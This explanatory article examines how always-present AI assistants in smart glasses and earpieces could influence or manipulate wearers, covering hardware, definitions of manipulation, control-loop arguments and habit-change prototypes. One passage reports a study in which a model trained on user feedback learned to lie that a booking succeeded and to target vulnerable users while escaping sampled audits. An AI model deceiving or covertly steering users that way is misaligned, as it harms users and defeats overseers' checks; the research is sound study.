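# Influence and manipulation by always-present AI assistants in glasses and earpieces

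## The devices, and what counts as manipulation

A wearable assistant is a conversational AI system that a person uses through glasses, earbuds, a pendant or another worn device. The best-known examples are the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica. Most of these glasses have a camera, several microphones and small speakers near the ears, and the wearer can ask the assistant about whatever is in front of her.

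An AI assistant in glasses or an earpiece can pick up what its wearer is looking at and whom she is talking to, and it can speak to her while she is still making up her mind. Some people see this as a new means of manipulation, some see it as a way for people to keep to their own goals, and others think the fears greatly overstate what persuasion can do. Few experiments have directly tested how worn assistants influence people, so much of the argument rests on research with phones and chatbots. The argument also depends on what the devices do and which kinds of influence should count as manipulation.

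### From sensor to speech

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen recent models from Meta, Xiaomi, Huawei and others. Most have a 12-megapixel camera, and all have three to six microphones. Motion sensors help the software infer what the wearer is doing. Running everything continuously would drain the small battery, so Xiaomi and RayNeo split the work between two chips. A very low-power chip monitors the motion sensors and checks the microphone for a wake word, the phrase that summons the assistant. The main processor sleeps until the small chip detects a request or some event in the surroundings. In these glasses, a microphone runs even when nobody has called the assistant, but most of the sound never reaches the main processor.

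Next, a multimodal model (one that takes in images and sound as well as text) interprets the scene. Yuan and colleagues note that such models are still too demanding for the chips in glasses, so the glasses do the simpler processing and send the rest to remote servers. This matters for influence because the software that chooses the assistant's words runs on a company's machines, and the company can change it overnight without changing the glasses.

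*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system built on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The camera delivers 24 frames a second. An app on the wearer's phone compresses about one frame per second and sends it, along with the sound, to Google's Gemini Live model over a connection that stays open. The model works on the raw audio instead of a transcript, so tone of voice is preserved. It either speaks or calls an agent named OpenClaw, which can browse the web, write email or search stored notes. A wearer holding a product can ask for its price and reviews, and tell the system to add it to her Amazon cart if they look good. The agent does the browsing and returns the result, and the model confirms it aloud. In a laboratory test, twelve people finished tasks 13 to 37 percent faster with this system than with the glasses alone or the agent alone, although the differences in time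 were not statistically significant in the shopping task (p = 0.47).

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, put the whole chain into one line, slightly simplified here:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁, αₜ) = F(o, sₜ, qₜ; B)

At time t the system has its recent observations o, a stored state sₜ that includes personal memory, and the wearer's intent qₜ. It works within a budget B for weight, power, heat and network use. F, the model and the software around it, uses these to produce feedback yₜ, an updated memory sₜ₊₁ and sometimes an action αₜ, such as setting a reminder or calling another program. Zhang and colleagues point out that the wearer can ask again if an answer is wrong, whereas a false memory or an unauthorised purchase can affect her long afterwards.

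The decision whether to speak is implicit in the symbol q, which stands for "explicit or inferred user intent". The wearer's intent is explicit when she asks a question, but if she has said nothing, the system has to infer it and then determine whether the inference justifies interrupting her.

Zhang and colleagues also say that a designer should maximize expected utility, U, subject to ceilings on delay, energy, heat, privacy risk and social disruption. By utility they mean usefulness in real tasks, but the mathematics would be the same if U counted sales at a nearby shop, and none of the five ceilings limits how far the system may steer the wearer. An influence objective would be part of U. It is the outcome that someone sets an assistant to bring about in its wearer, such as a purchase or a walk.

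The last step is delivering the assistant's response to the wearer through sound or a display in the lens. Open-ear speakers don't block the ear, so the wearer hears the assistant along with street noise and conversation. The Meta Ray-Ban Display also has a small screen in one lens. According to Meta (2025), the screen sits slightly to the side of the wearer's view and disappears after a few seconds without use.

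### Answering, waiting and speaking first

Assistants differ in who starts the exchange. An on-request assistant does nothing visible until the wearer says a wake word or presses a button. An always-available assistant keeps sensing through the day, so the wearer can just start talking and the assistant already has the context. A proactive assistant decides when to speak or show something.

A device can have either availability or initiative without the other. VisionClaw takes in sound and images continuously during a session, but when four of its authors wore it in daily life, they started all 555 exchanges themselves. A price alert needs only a feed of prices and permission to interrupt, with no camera or microphone.

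The label "always-on" may also be misleading. The four authors logged 25.8 hours over a combined 55 days of use, or about 28 minutes a day each, which is far short of all-day use.

For manipulation, the important difference between assistants is how much the wearer still controls. When an assistant only responds to requests, she picks the moment and the subject, and it can shape only the answer. An assistant that senses constantly can also draw on what it knows about her day. One that speaks up unprompted also chooses the timing and the subject, including what to leave unmentioned. From an engineering perspective, Yuan and colleagues note that proactive help may save effort but can also interrupt the wearer, expose sensitive context or act on a wrong guess about what she wants.

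### What the products offered in December 2026

Meta announced at its Connect conference in September 2025 that, as batteries and efficiency improved, its assistant would move "from something you prompt with a wake word to an always-available assistant". At the time, its continuous mode, called live AI, lasted "an hour or two" on glasses that otherwise ran for up to eight hours of mixed use. Looking back on that year in *Charting the Next Frontier With AI*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that the assistant would eventually be "a fully proactive helper that gets things done all on its own". His example was a pair of Oakley sports glasses that take pictures unasked at the right moment of a run, which involves some initiative but leaves the runner's choices alone.

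A year later, Meta announced plenty of hardware at Connect 2026 but, in the available coverage, no always-available assistant. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a tally of the announcements with prices and dates, lists a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta at $449, with an hour more battery life, and the camera-free Ray-Ban Meta Audio at $349, which runs for up to 12 hours. It doesn't list an all-day assistant. The Associated Press report, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), doesn't mention one either. It says Meta was still working to bring Muse, its new agent for errands such as booking tables and ordering groceries, to the glasses. An analyst's account, Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), describes Muse on glasses as a preview. News coverage can miss a software setting, so this isn't proof. Still, an earlier check of Meta's past Connect promises by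 the tally's compilers found that all five products with a price and a date had shipped on time, and the always-available assistant had neither a price nor a date.

Meta's glasses therefore still mainly responded on request. The own-brand Meta Glasses, which the company introduced in 2026 from $299, have a dedicated button for calling up the assistant.

The closest thing to a proactive product in Meta's catalogue is Muse Charm, a palm-sized device that Meta promised for December 2026. At the start of that month, Meta's product page listed it at $299 with only a "Notify me" button. In the basic mode, the user presses once and asks a question. Meta also promises "timely suggestions" on the page. The pictures there show a rain forecast with a proposal to find something fun indoors, a reminder to leave for a birthday party and bring the cake, and a cheaper flight to Rome with an offer to book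 it, which is already a prompt to buy. Meta could generate all of these from calendars, forecasts and price feeds, without a camera.

Google and Samsung were behind Meta. Google said in December 2025 that its first glasses would arrive in 2026, including a screen-free kind for talking to its Gemini assistant. This suggests that the assistant would work in the on-request mode at launch. In September 2026, Techsponential still listed the two companies' joint devices among wearables "in various states of readiness".

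Some pendants and wristbands had adopted constant listening earlier. Bee, a wristband whose maker Amazon agreed to buy in July 2025, was sold that year as a device that keeps its microphone on unless the wearer mutes it, and turns the day's talk into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. It is therefore always available as a listener, and takes a little initiative through its reminders. The maker of Friend, a pendant announced in 2024, promised constant listening and more initiative, with software that chooses when to message the wearer's phone. Sound takes much less power to process than video, which probably explains part of why these devices came first. Liu and colleagues gave VisionClaw an audio-only mode to save battery.

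UploadVR reports Meta's figure of more than 7 million smart glasses sold in 2025, with daily use tripling in a year. Meta wrote in 2026 that unit sales had more than tripled year over year. Growth then eased. According to trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026), sales of the Meta glasses slowed after a strong start to the year, and ordinary eyewear drove the third-quarter results. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* also describes moderating growth. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of €7,486 million, up 9.0 percent, but that figure covers the whole group, including ordinary spectacles. Unit sales overstate how many people an assistant could influence, since many buyers want the glasses for music, calls or photographs, and the Techsponential analyst uses them most for podcasts.

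### Influence, persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of these terms and covers anything that changes what a person believes, notices or does, such as a shouted warning or an advertisement. Persuasion is influence through reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh. An assistant that recommends a café because it has free seats and stays open until seven is persuading its wearer, who can check both claims by looking through the window.

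A nudge shifts people's choices by changing how or when options appear, without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word in *Nudge* (2008), added that a nudge must not change economic incentives much. An assistant nudges the wearer if it reads out three cafés with the nearest first, or if it holds the suggestion back until the wearer has stopped at a crossing.

Manipulation is harder to define. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat it as hidden influence, in which the manipulator steers someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is hidden in this sense when the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it even if she tried. The weakness may be one that nearly everybody has, such as the habit of sticking with a default, or it may be personal and temporary, like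 grief or fatigue. They object to manipulation because it takes over a person's decision while leaving her with the impression that she made it, whereas someone who is openly threatened knows that another person is coercing her.

On this account, a default that works only because nobody notices it is a manipulative nudge, but a calorie label is not, because it works in full view. Glasses may make such unnoticed influence easier. In *Invisible Influence* (2019), Susser argues that people stop paying attention to technologies they are used to, which leaves them open to manipulation through those technologies. Meta presents going unnoticed as a virtue, saying it wants tools that "fade into the background" when the wearer does not need them.

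Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. A guilt trip usually happens in plain sight, and most people would still call it manipulative. A wider definition counts influence as manipulation if it bypasses a person's own judgement, either by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness. Glasses that openly badgered a recovering gambler outside a betting shop would qualify. This definition could also cover a good deal of ordinary salesmanship, so it relies heavily on the condition about bypassing judgement to exclude harmless cases.

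Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, start from another worry, that a system might learn to manipulate people although nobody who built it wanted that. They sort the existing definitions by four factors, which can serve as tests:

- **Incentive:** would changing the person improve the system's score on whatever its makers train it to achieve?
- **Intent:** does the system behave as though that change were its aim, so that it would act differently if the action had no such effect? This is a test of behaviour and requires no view about whether software has a mind.
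- **Covertness:** is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence her?
- **Harm:** does the influence leave her worse off?

The definition they propose uses only three of the four, leaving out harm. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. On their view, a system could therefore manipulate someone for her own good.

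### The café

Suppose a woman is walking home after a long shift. Her glasses register that she has slowed down and yawned twice, and a voice in her ear mentions a quiet café on the left where she could sit down. She could hear the same words in two different situations. In the first, she told the assistant that morning to point out somewhere to rest if she seemed tired. In the second, she asked for nothing, but the café pays for every customer the assistant sends, and the operator has set the system to speak when wearers are tired because tired people accept more suggestions.

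| Test | She asked to be told | The café paid |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and co-authors) | No. She set the rule herself | Yes. She can see neither the payment nor the use of her tiredness |
| Exploited weakness (Susser and co-authors) | No. Her tiredness triggers help that she requested | Yes. Her tiredness is the reason for the timing |
| Incentive (Carroll and co-authors) | To carry out her instruction | To get her through the door |
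| Intent (Carroll and co-authors) | To offer her a rest | To produce a visit |
| Covertness (Carroll and co-authors) | No | Yes |
| Harm (Carroll and co-authors) | None likely | Perhaps a little money, perhaps nothing |

Under both accounts, only the second version is manipulation, but small changes to the story make the definitions give different results. If the café pays in secret but the suggestion comes at a random moment, the influence is still hidden but no longer targets a weakness, so it does not meet the definition in *Online Manipulation*. It still meets the one that Carroll and his co-authors propose, and it meets the wider definition too if hiding the payment is enough to bypass her judgement. If the voice instead adds the word "sponsored", she knows about the money and can discount the advice. She still does not know that the system waited until she was tired, and the timing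 may have done more to make her go in than the choice of café.

An engineer with access to the system could apply the intent test by replaying the same walk with the payment set to zero. If the assistant names another café or stays silent, the payment caused the suggestion. The wearer cannot run this check because she hears only one version of the walk.

The harm test, which treats manipulation as bad only when it hurts someone, provides the weakest grounds for objecting to the paid version. She may enjoy the coffee, and the loss on any single afternoon is trivial. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would object even if the coffee were excellent, because the choice was not fully hers.

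Similar behavior can arise without an advertiser. Suppose the company trains the assistant to make suggestions that wearers accept, which seems like a reasonable measure of usefulness. Over many walks, the system learns that people accept more often when they are tired, and it starts to hold its suggestions until then. Each response shapes the next attempt, a cycle that some critics describe in terms of control theory. Nobody at the company chose to target fatigue, and nobody lied to the wearer. Accounts of manipulation that depend on identifying a manipulator have trouble with this case. The tests from Carroll and his co-authors handle it better, because the training creates the incentive, the system times its suggestions according to their effect, and the wearer doesn't know this is happening.

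## The case that an assistant that senses and adapts is a new danger

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who worked on augmented reality for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, has built his case against unregulated wearable assistants around this kind of cycle. (Augmented reality adds virtual objects to a person's view of the real world.) In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) warned that people would soon be talking, without realising it, to software meant to sell them a product, make them believe a falsehood or get personal data out of them. He has since extended the argument from chatbots to glasses and earbuds. Legal scholars had made much the same case about websites and phones years earlier. The argument depends on several premises that researchers have only partly tested.

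### A thermostat with a person in place of the house

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, borrows a model from control theory, the part of engineering concerned with holding a system at a chosen target. In a heated house, the homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual temperature, and a thermostat turns the heater on or off to close the gap. In Rosenberg's model, the system being controlled is a person wearing the device. The target is an influence objective, such as a sponsor's request to get the wearer into a particular shop to buy a particular product. Cameras, microphones and location tracking, perhaps with eye trackers and heart-rate monitors, monitor the wearer. A generative AI system acts as the thermostat by choosing what the wearer hears and sees.

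What he calls the "AI Manipulation Problem" is the risk that arises when a system goes through four steps with someone:

1. It tries to influence her.
2. It detects her reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics to suit that reaction.
4. It repeats the cycle to get as close as it can to the objective.

An assistant can sense and adapt through speech alone. In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg imagines an agent that spreads misinformation about a political candidate. It uses stored personal data to pick a casual style and emotional arguments for one listener, and formal language and logic for another. When a listener objects, the agent judges whether her resistance is factual or emotional and answers accordingly. The platform can also record which approaches worked on her so the agent can use them in the next conversation.

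Rosenberg argues that conversation makes an assistant's influence worse than ordinary advertising. In a 2024 essay for VentureBeat, he points out that good salespeople chat with a customer instead of handing over a brochure. They ask questions to bring out her doubts, then shape the pitch around them. An assistant could do the same while knowing far more about her. She would also have no obvious moment to become wary, because the same voice has been giving her useful reminders all day. Refusing to wear an assistant may also become difficult. Rosenberg expects people without one to feel at a disadvantage beside those who have one, until wearing it "will not even feel like a choice".

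The thermostat comparison leaves out a difficulty. A heater predictably warms the house, but nobody knows in advance which remarks will persuade a particular wearer and which will put her off. The controller has to predict this or learn it by trying. Its predictions within a single conversation may be quite good, because a language model is trained on a great deal of human argument and a wearer who says "too expensive" has revealed her objection. Rosenberg also expects these systems to learn which tactics work on each of us. That takes repeated attempts, and the argument depends heavily on how many are needed.

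### Tool or prosthetic

Rosenberg (2026) argues that a worn assistant is a prosthetic. He calls it naive to reply, as people often do, that AI is only a tool whose effects depend on how its owner uses it. A tool such as a bicycle amplifies its user's effort, and the user stays in control. A worn assistant also takes input from its user, by tracking what she does and talking with her, but its output goes back into her thinking. Steve Jobs once described the personal computer as a bicycle for the mind. In another essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg asks whether the wearer, the AI agent or the company that deployed it would be steering if a worn assistant were such a bicycle. He expects some mixture of all three.

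The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A search engine on a laptop also returns results that shape the next query, and a hearing aid is a prosthetic that does not try to persuade its wearer. Rosenberg's cases differ in whether a system observes the person and acts on her in pursuit of some objective, which a phone can also do. The contrast also fits proactive assistants much better than those that wait for a request, as Meta's glasses still mainly did in December 2026. But wearing the device matters in practice because it extends the loop to times and places where people are not looking at a screen, including the minute in front of the shop.

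### Seven advantages over the wearer

Rosenberg lists seven asymmetries between a conversational agent and the person it talks to. The last column of this table is an assessment of how much a worn device adds to what a laptop chatbot already has.

| Asymmetry | The agent's advantage, according to Rosenberg | What wearing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | It has the person's profile, tastes and politics; she knows nothing about it | Much: it can observe her daily life |
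| Emotional | It reads her face and voice; its own displays of feeling are fabricated | Some, depending on the sensors |
| Continuity | It remembers which tactics worked on her, while it can appear to her as many different characters | Much: more encounters to learn from |
| Information | It can produce more facts than she can check during the conversation | Little, though checking is harder on foot |
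| Strategic | Its makers can train it in sales, negotiation and psychology | Little |
| Intelligence | It may reason and plan better than she does | Little |
| Authority | She may defer to it because it is usually right | Some: it helps her all day |

Several of these asymmetries overlap, and none amounts to manipulation by itself. A doctor knows more than her patient, remembers his history and enjoys his deference, and he is usually better off for it. The asymmetries become dangerous when the agent pursues an aim that its user doesn't share, because they remove the user's means of noticing or resisting. The emotional asymmetry is unusual in this respect because people are used to judging a stranger's honesty by voice and manner, and the company can choose a synthetic voice's signals for effect.

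### What a voice can do, and what needs augmented reality

In one of Rosenberg's scenarios, a man who is thinking about buying a car sits in a coffeehouse wearing augmented reality glasses. While he looks away, the system adds a photorealistic couple to the next table. They chat, and the system tracks his gaze and pupils to detect when he starts to listen. Then the couple talk about how happy they are with the car they have just bought. They discuss performance if he perks up at the mention of the engine, and drop the sound system if it bores him. He says nothing and believes he is overhearing real customers.

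Ordinary smart glasses can't produce this scene. They only annotate the view with things like labels and arrows, and Rosenberg distinguishes them from what he calls true augmented reality, in which the wearer's brain accepts a virtual object as part of the room. This process is called distal attribution. It also happens when a walker feels soft mud at the far end of her stick, although the sensation arises in her hand. For the brain to accept virtual objects this way, they have to stay fixed in space and interact realistically with real ones, and sight, sound and touch have to be synchronized. In the Air Force research, a 70-millisecond delay between the senses could spoil the effect.

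Rosenberg thinks the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 have crossed this threshold, but both are bulky headsets. In July 2026, the journalist Nilay Patel said that no chip small enough to fit in the arm of a pair of glasses could do the necessary processing in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). A maker must either send the video to the cloud or build something the size of a Vision Pro.

Many of Rosenberg's examples therefore need later hardware. In one, a passer-by's football shirt advertises a bar to a single fan. In others, shop lighting brightens over the expensive shelf, and virtual construction fences hide a homeless encampment. Later hardware would also be needed for the scene in *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film about these dangers that he often cites, in which each member of a family sees a different virtual waiter.

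Audio glasses can still carry out all four steps. They can recommend one shop and leave out another, choose when to speak, answer objections and register whether the wearer went in. If they have a camera, they can also detect what she picked up. They could conceivably fake an overheard conversation, since sound from open-ear speakers blends with the noise of the room, but she could simply turn her head and see that the next table was empty. The realistic near-term danger is a familiar voice giving slanted advice, which is less dramatic than the simulated couple and probably easier to overlook.

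### The argument before the glasses

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described much of this in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He built on "market manipulation", a term Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined in 1999 for the way companies exploit predictable errors of judgement. For example, shops charge $9.99 because buyers read it as closer to $9 than to $10. That trick is the same for everyone and costs each buyer little, but Calo argued that technology would let companies tailor manipulation to each person. When people shop through devices that somebody else designed, a company can record what they do and control every detail of what they see. It can also approach them whenever it chooses, because they "carry or even wear" a connection to it. Calo named glasses and watches among the objects that would make such approaches more common.

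Calo opens with a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products in such "prime vulnerability moments". He then imagines a dieter who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when his willpower is lowest. Calo based this example on psychological research that treated willpower as a supply that runs down during the day, and large replications have since found that effect to be close to zero. His broader point still holds, because a company can exploit a pattern without understanding it. It can search millions of transactions for circumstances in which people buy against their own interest, and then wait for those circumstances to return. If the data showed that people overpay for silver jewellery after a power cut, for example, a seller could advertise it to them after the next one.

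Companies can also vary the pitch to suit the customer. In persuasion profiling, a technique that Maurits Kaptein and colleagues studied, a follower of fashion sees a toothpaste described as a best seller, while someone who fears missing out reads "while supplies last". Calo argues that this goes beyond what salespeople have always done, because a salesperson can size up only one customer at a time and a mass advertiser gives millions of people the same pitch. Digital selling can tailor the pitch to each of those millions, which he calls "the systemization of the personal". He doesn't condemn all of it, since a website that enlarges its text for a reader with poor sight is also adapting to a personal weakness. He sees a warning sign when a company personalises on this scale and its interests diverge from the customer's.

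Karen Yeung, a legal scholar then at King's College London, contributed the idea of a feedback loop to this argument. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and recalculates it from the driver's current position if she ignores it. Yeung calls this continuously updated, personalised guidance a hypernudge. She analyses it with a model from the study of regulation, in which any control system gathers information, sets a standard and changes behaviour to meet it. Rosenberg calls the same three parts the sensor, the objective and the controller.

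The system in Yeung's feedback loop adjusts the choices it offers a person as their behaviour and surroundings change, sends data back to the company for other uses, and adjusts everyone's choices in response to population-wide trends. Yeung also stresses that one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects a vehicle or two at a time.

Google Maps also shows how Rosenberg and Calo disagree about what makes a persuasive loop wrong. The driver chose the destination, so the loop mostly serves her interests. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban persuasive loops with only narrow exceptions, while Calo would intervene only when the company's incentives clearly conflict with the customer's. Calo's test fits ordinary cases better because it leaves a navigation voice alone. It is harder to apply to an assistant that sometimes serves its wearer and sometimes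 a sponsor, and the wearer may be unable to tell which.

### Can the glasses tell how she feels?

Rosenberg's second step requires the system to detect a reaction. *egoEMOTION* (Jammot, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few direct tests of this with glasses. The researchers recorded 43 people wearing Project Aria glasses, a Meta research model with cameras that film the eyes as well as the surroundings. The participants watched nine short clips and did seven activities, such as eating unpleasant jelly beans, playing a horror game and writing to someone they had lost. They reported their emotions after each task. The researchers then trained software on all but one of the participants and tested it on the person left out.

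The software, using only data from the glasses, identified the strongest of nine emotions with an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.11 for guessing. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) It scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for guessing, on the simpler task of telling high from low on three scales of feeling, such as pleasantness. It scored 0.65 for disgust but only 0.12 for excitement, which a seller might care about most, and that was slightly worse than guessing. It was barely better than guessing at personality, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.53.

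Head movement alone scored 0.44 on the nine emotions, which matters because ordinary smart glasses already contain motion sensors. But everyone did the same sixteen tasks, so the software may partly have recognised the task instead of the feeling. Jammot and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that head movement worked better during the clips, when everyone was sitting and watching, than during the varied activities. Most participants were students, and the software summarised whole tasks lasting from under a minute to six minutes. Rosenberg's controller would have to follow reactions from one sentence to the next, which Jammot and colleagues didn't attempt.

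Emotion is no easier to detect from voice. In a 2025 competition to recognise emotion in natural speech, the winning system, *MEDUSA* (2025), was right about 43 percent of the time. *Lessons Learnt* (2025), which used the same competition's data, lists eight categories, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. Newer models may well do better, but at this accuracy, a system that tailored its persuasion to each emotion it detected would often respond to the wrong emotion.

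Rosenberg's claim that AI will read emotions with superhuman skill therefore goes well beyond these results. However, his loop does not need that skill, because a record of which suggestions the wearer accepted provides enough feedback. A location signal or a payment record can show that she walked into the café, which is much easier to observe than whether she felt wistful on the way.

### Tactics and objectives

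The easiest premise to accept is that an assistant has several tactics. A language model can phrase the same suggestion in many ways, and a proactive assistant can also vary when it makes the suggestion, how it orders the options and what it leaves out. But if a wearer responds about equally to all of these versions, an assistant that adapts will be little more persuasive than one that makes a single decent pitch.

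The danger also requires someone to give the assistant an objective that isn't the wearer's. Rosenberg says manipulation could become widespread if the industry pays for these devices through advertising. Hanson and Kysar, whom Calo follows, offer an economic argument that supports him: firms that decline to exploit customers' errors may lose out to competitors that do. A company that makes its money from hardware sales or subscriptions has more to lose from a scandal than one that relies on advertising, though it too may want customers to wear the device more and buy the next one.

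As the café example suggested, an assistant may manipulate people without a sponsor. Carroll and his co-authors had worried about such unintended manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced it in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training, and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one scenario, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

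In another scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated users were independent-minded and a small minority were gullible or over-dependent, with hints about these traits in each user's background. Even when only 2 percent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else proper advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

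The experiment can't show how often real wearers would reward such behaviour or reveal their weakness, because the users were simulated and the researchers had written the clues to that weakness into the text. It does show that an objective as innocent as user satisfaction can produce the behaviour. An assistant that hears its wearer all day might also come across plenty of real clues. Experiments on sponsored chatbots test more directly whether a paid objective would work on real buyers.

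### How many attempts the learning takes

The number of attempts can be estimated with a standard rule of thumb for comparing two success rates:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here n is the number of prompts needed for each tactic, p is the base rate at which people accept a suggestion, and d is the difference to be detected. The factor 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose wearers accept 20 percent of suggestions and the assistant makes ten a day.

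| Difference between tactics | Prompts per tactic | Both tactics | One wearer | 100,000 wearers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 256 | 512 | 51 days | 44 seconds |
| 2 percentage points | 6,400 | 12,800 | 3.5 years | 18 minutes |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it, so small effects take a long time to find in one person. Even the 51-day estimate is optimistic. If only one prompt in ten concerns a purchase, a ten-point difference takes about 17 months to find and a two-point difference takes 35 years. The wearer's habits will have changed by then, and she may well stop wearing the glasses after hearing hundreds of sales suggestions.

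A company can run the same trials across a population almost at once. This takes 18 minutes if prompts arrive evenly around the clock and the company sees each result immediately. If purchases take a day to show up, it has to wait a day for the results. Companies have experimented on this scale before; Yeung recounts that Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between them.

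Pooling data across wearers also helps make up for weak sensors. Suppose a wearer is tired half the time, and accepts 30 percent of suggestions when tired and 20 percent when rested. If the glasses judge her tiredness correctly 70 percent of the time, the measured difference in acceptance shrinks from ten percentage points to four. Detecting the smaller difference takes about six times as many prompts, which are hard to collect from one wearer but easy to collect from 100,000.

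Learning across a population is therefore much easier than learning one person's weak points. This favours Calo's and Yeung's version of the argument over Rosenberg's, in which the assistant gradually learns each person's weak points. Between these two cases, a company can learn about kinds of people. If 2 percent of the 100,000 wearers share a recognisable vulnerability, those 2,000 people generate 20,000 prompts a day, enough to detect the two-point difference in about 15 hours. The assistant then only needs to recognise that a new wearer belongs to the group.

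The formula also uses a scientist's standard of proof, which a company doesn't need to meet. A company can profit on average by gradually shifting towards whichever tactic is working best so far, even if it is sometimes wrong about an individual. It can start each new wearer on the tactic that works best for people like her and change course only if she responds unusually. A rule against storing each person's responses, which Rosenberg favours, would slow the adjustment to individuals, but the faster learning across wearers would continue as long as the company could still pool its results.

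## The case that a wearable assistant can serve its wearer's own goals

In Rosenberg's thermostat comparison, a sponsor or platform sets the target and the wearer is the house. Researchers who build assistants for changing habits want the wearer to set the target herself. They start from the fact that people often fail to do what they have decided to do, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimated in a 2016 review that people carry out about half of their intentions. If a woman has resolved to stop drinking soda, an assistant that speaks up as she reaches for a can, on this view, strengthens her agency by helping her act on her own decision.

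Defenders of such devices can add that the wearer is already being influenced at the snack counter. The shop chose what to put at eye level, and the soda company chose the colours on the can. The assistant would at least remind her of what she wanted before she got there.

### Fogg and the opportune moment

Stanford psychologist BJ Fogg named the study of computers as persuasive technologies "captology" as a graduate student in 1993, according to MIT Technology Review (2010). *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. This definition includes nudges and manipulation but requires intent, so a rainstorm that causes people to buy umbrellas doesn't count as persuasion.

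Fogg argued that computers have no intentions of their own, so the intent behind a persuasive device comes from people. It may come from the maker, as when a company designs a video game to teach children healthy habits. It may come from someone who gives the device to another person, as when a mother gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised. It may also come from the user, as when someone buys a calorie counter to change how she eats. Fogg called the user's own intent "autogenous", or self-produced, and the case for wearable assistants rests on it. He also noted that one device can fall into several categories. A pair of glasses could serve both the wearer's intent to eat better and the maker's intent to sell her things.

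Fogg also borrowed the Greek word kairos, the opportune moment, for the time when a suggestion is most likely to work. In his 2009 behaviour model, as the design site Learning Loop summarises it, people act when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. A reminder to drink water is useless to someone in a meeting with no water, but it may work as she walks past the kitchen tap. Her phone probably can't detect the tap, but a camera in her glasses can. This is why builders expect more from worn assistants than from phone apps, although only field trials can show whether well-timed prompts change behaviour for long.

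In 032c's interview *Meet DR. BJ FOGG*, Fogg said his first principle was to help people "do what they already want to do". He meant this partly as commercial advice, since he thinks most products that ignore it will fail. He also conceded that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, such as lots of Doritos, and that companies can succeed by providing them. The principle therefore doesn't determine what an assistant should do for a wearer who wants both soda and a healthier diet. The builders answer that it should serve the goal the wearer stated in advance.

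### Mirai, a nudge in the wearer's own voice

Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2025), in *Mirai*, built a prototype on this principle. They argue that habit apps fall short because they wait for the user to open them, know little about her situation and respond with generic charts. Mirai works in six steps:

1. **Setup.** The user states her goals and describes her ideal self. Software from the company ElevenLabs clones her voice.
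2. **Sensing.** A camera takes five frames a second, and Bluetooth headphones pick up speech. The system discards blurry and near-identical frames and analyses the video in batches of ten, or about two seconds' worth.
3. **Description.** The AI model GPT-4o describes the scene in up to two sentences, including what the user is doing with the objects around her.
4. **Relevance.** A second GPT model compares the description with her goal and the conversation so far, and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure".
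5. **Filtering.** A simple rule limits how often the system can respond.
6. **Speech.** GPT-4o either stays silent or writes one short sentence in the first person, which the headphones play in her cloned voice.

If Sₜ is the answer from step 4 at time step t, the rule in step 5 allows a response only when

Sₜ = yes, and either Sₜ₋₁ ≠ yes or t is a multiple of 3.

The system can respond when a temptation first appears and at every third step while it lasts. GPT-4o is also instructed to look for a moment when the user hasn't spoken for a while and nobody else is talking.

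The hardest part is working out what the wearer is about to do. Two examples in the second model's instructions, both involving a user who is trying to eat healthily, show how fine the judgement is. The correct answer is "yes" for a bag of chicken-flavoured crackers near a mug, but "no" for a bag of chips beside a drink and a phone, apparently because the second person seems to be working. Fang and colleagues call detecting intentions reliably a fundamental challenge.

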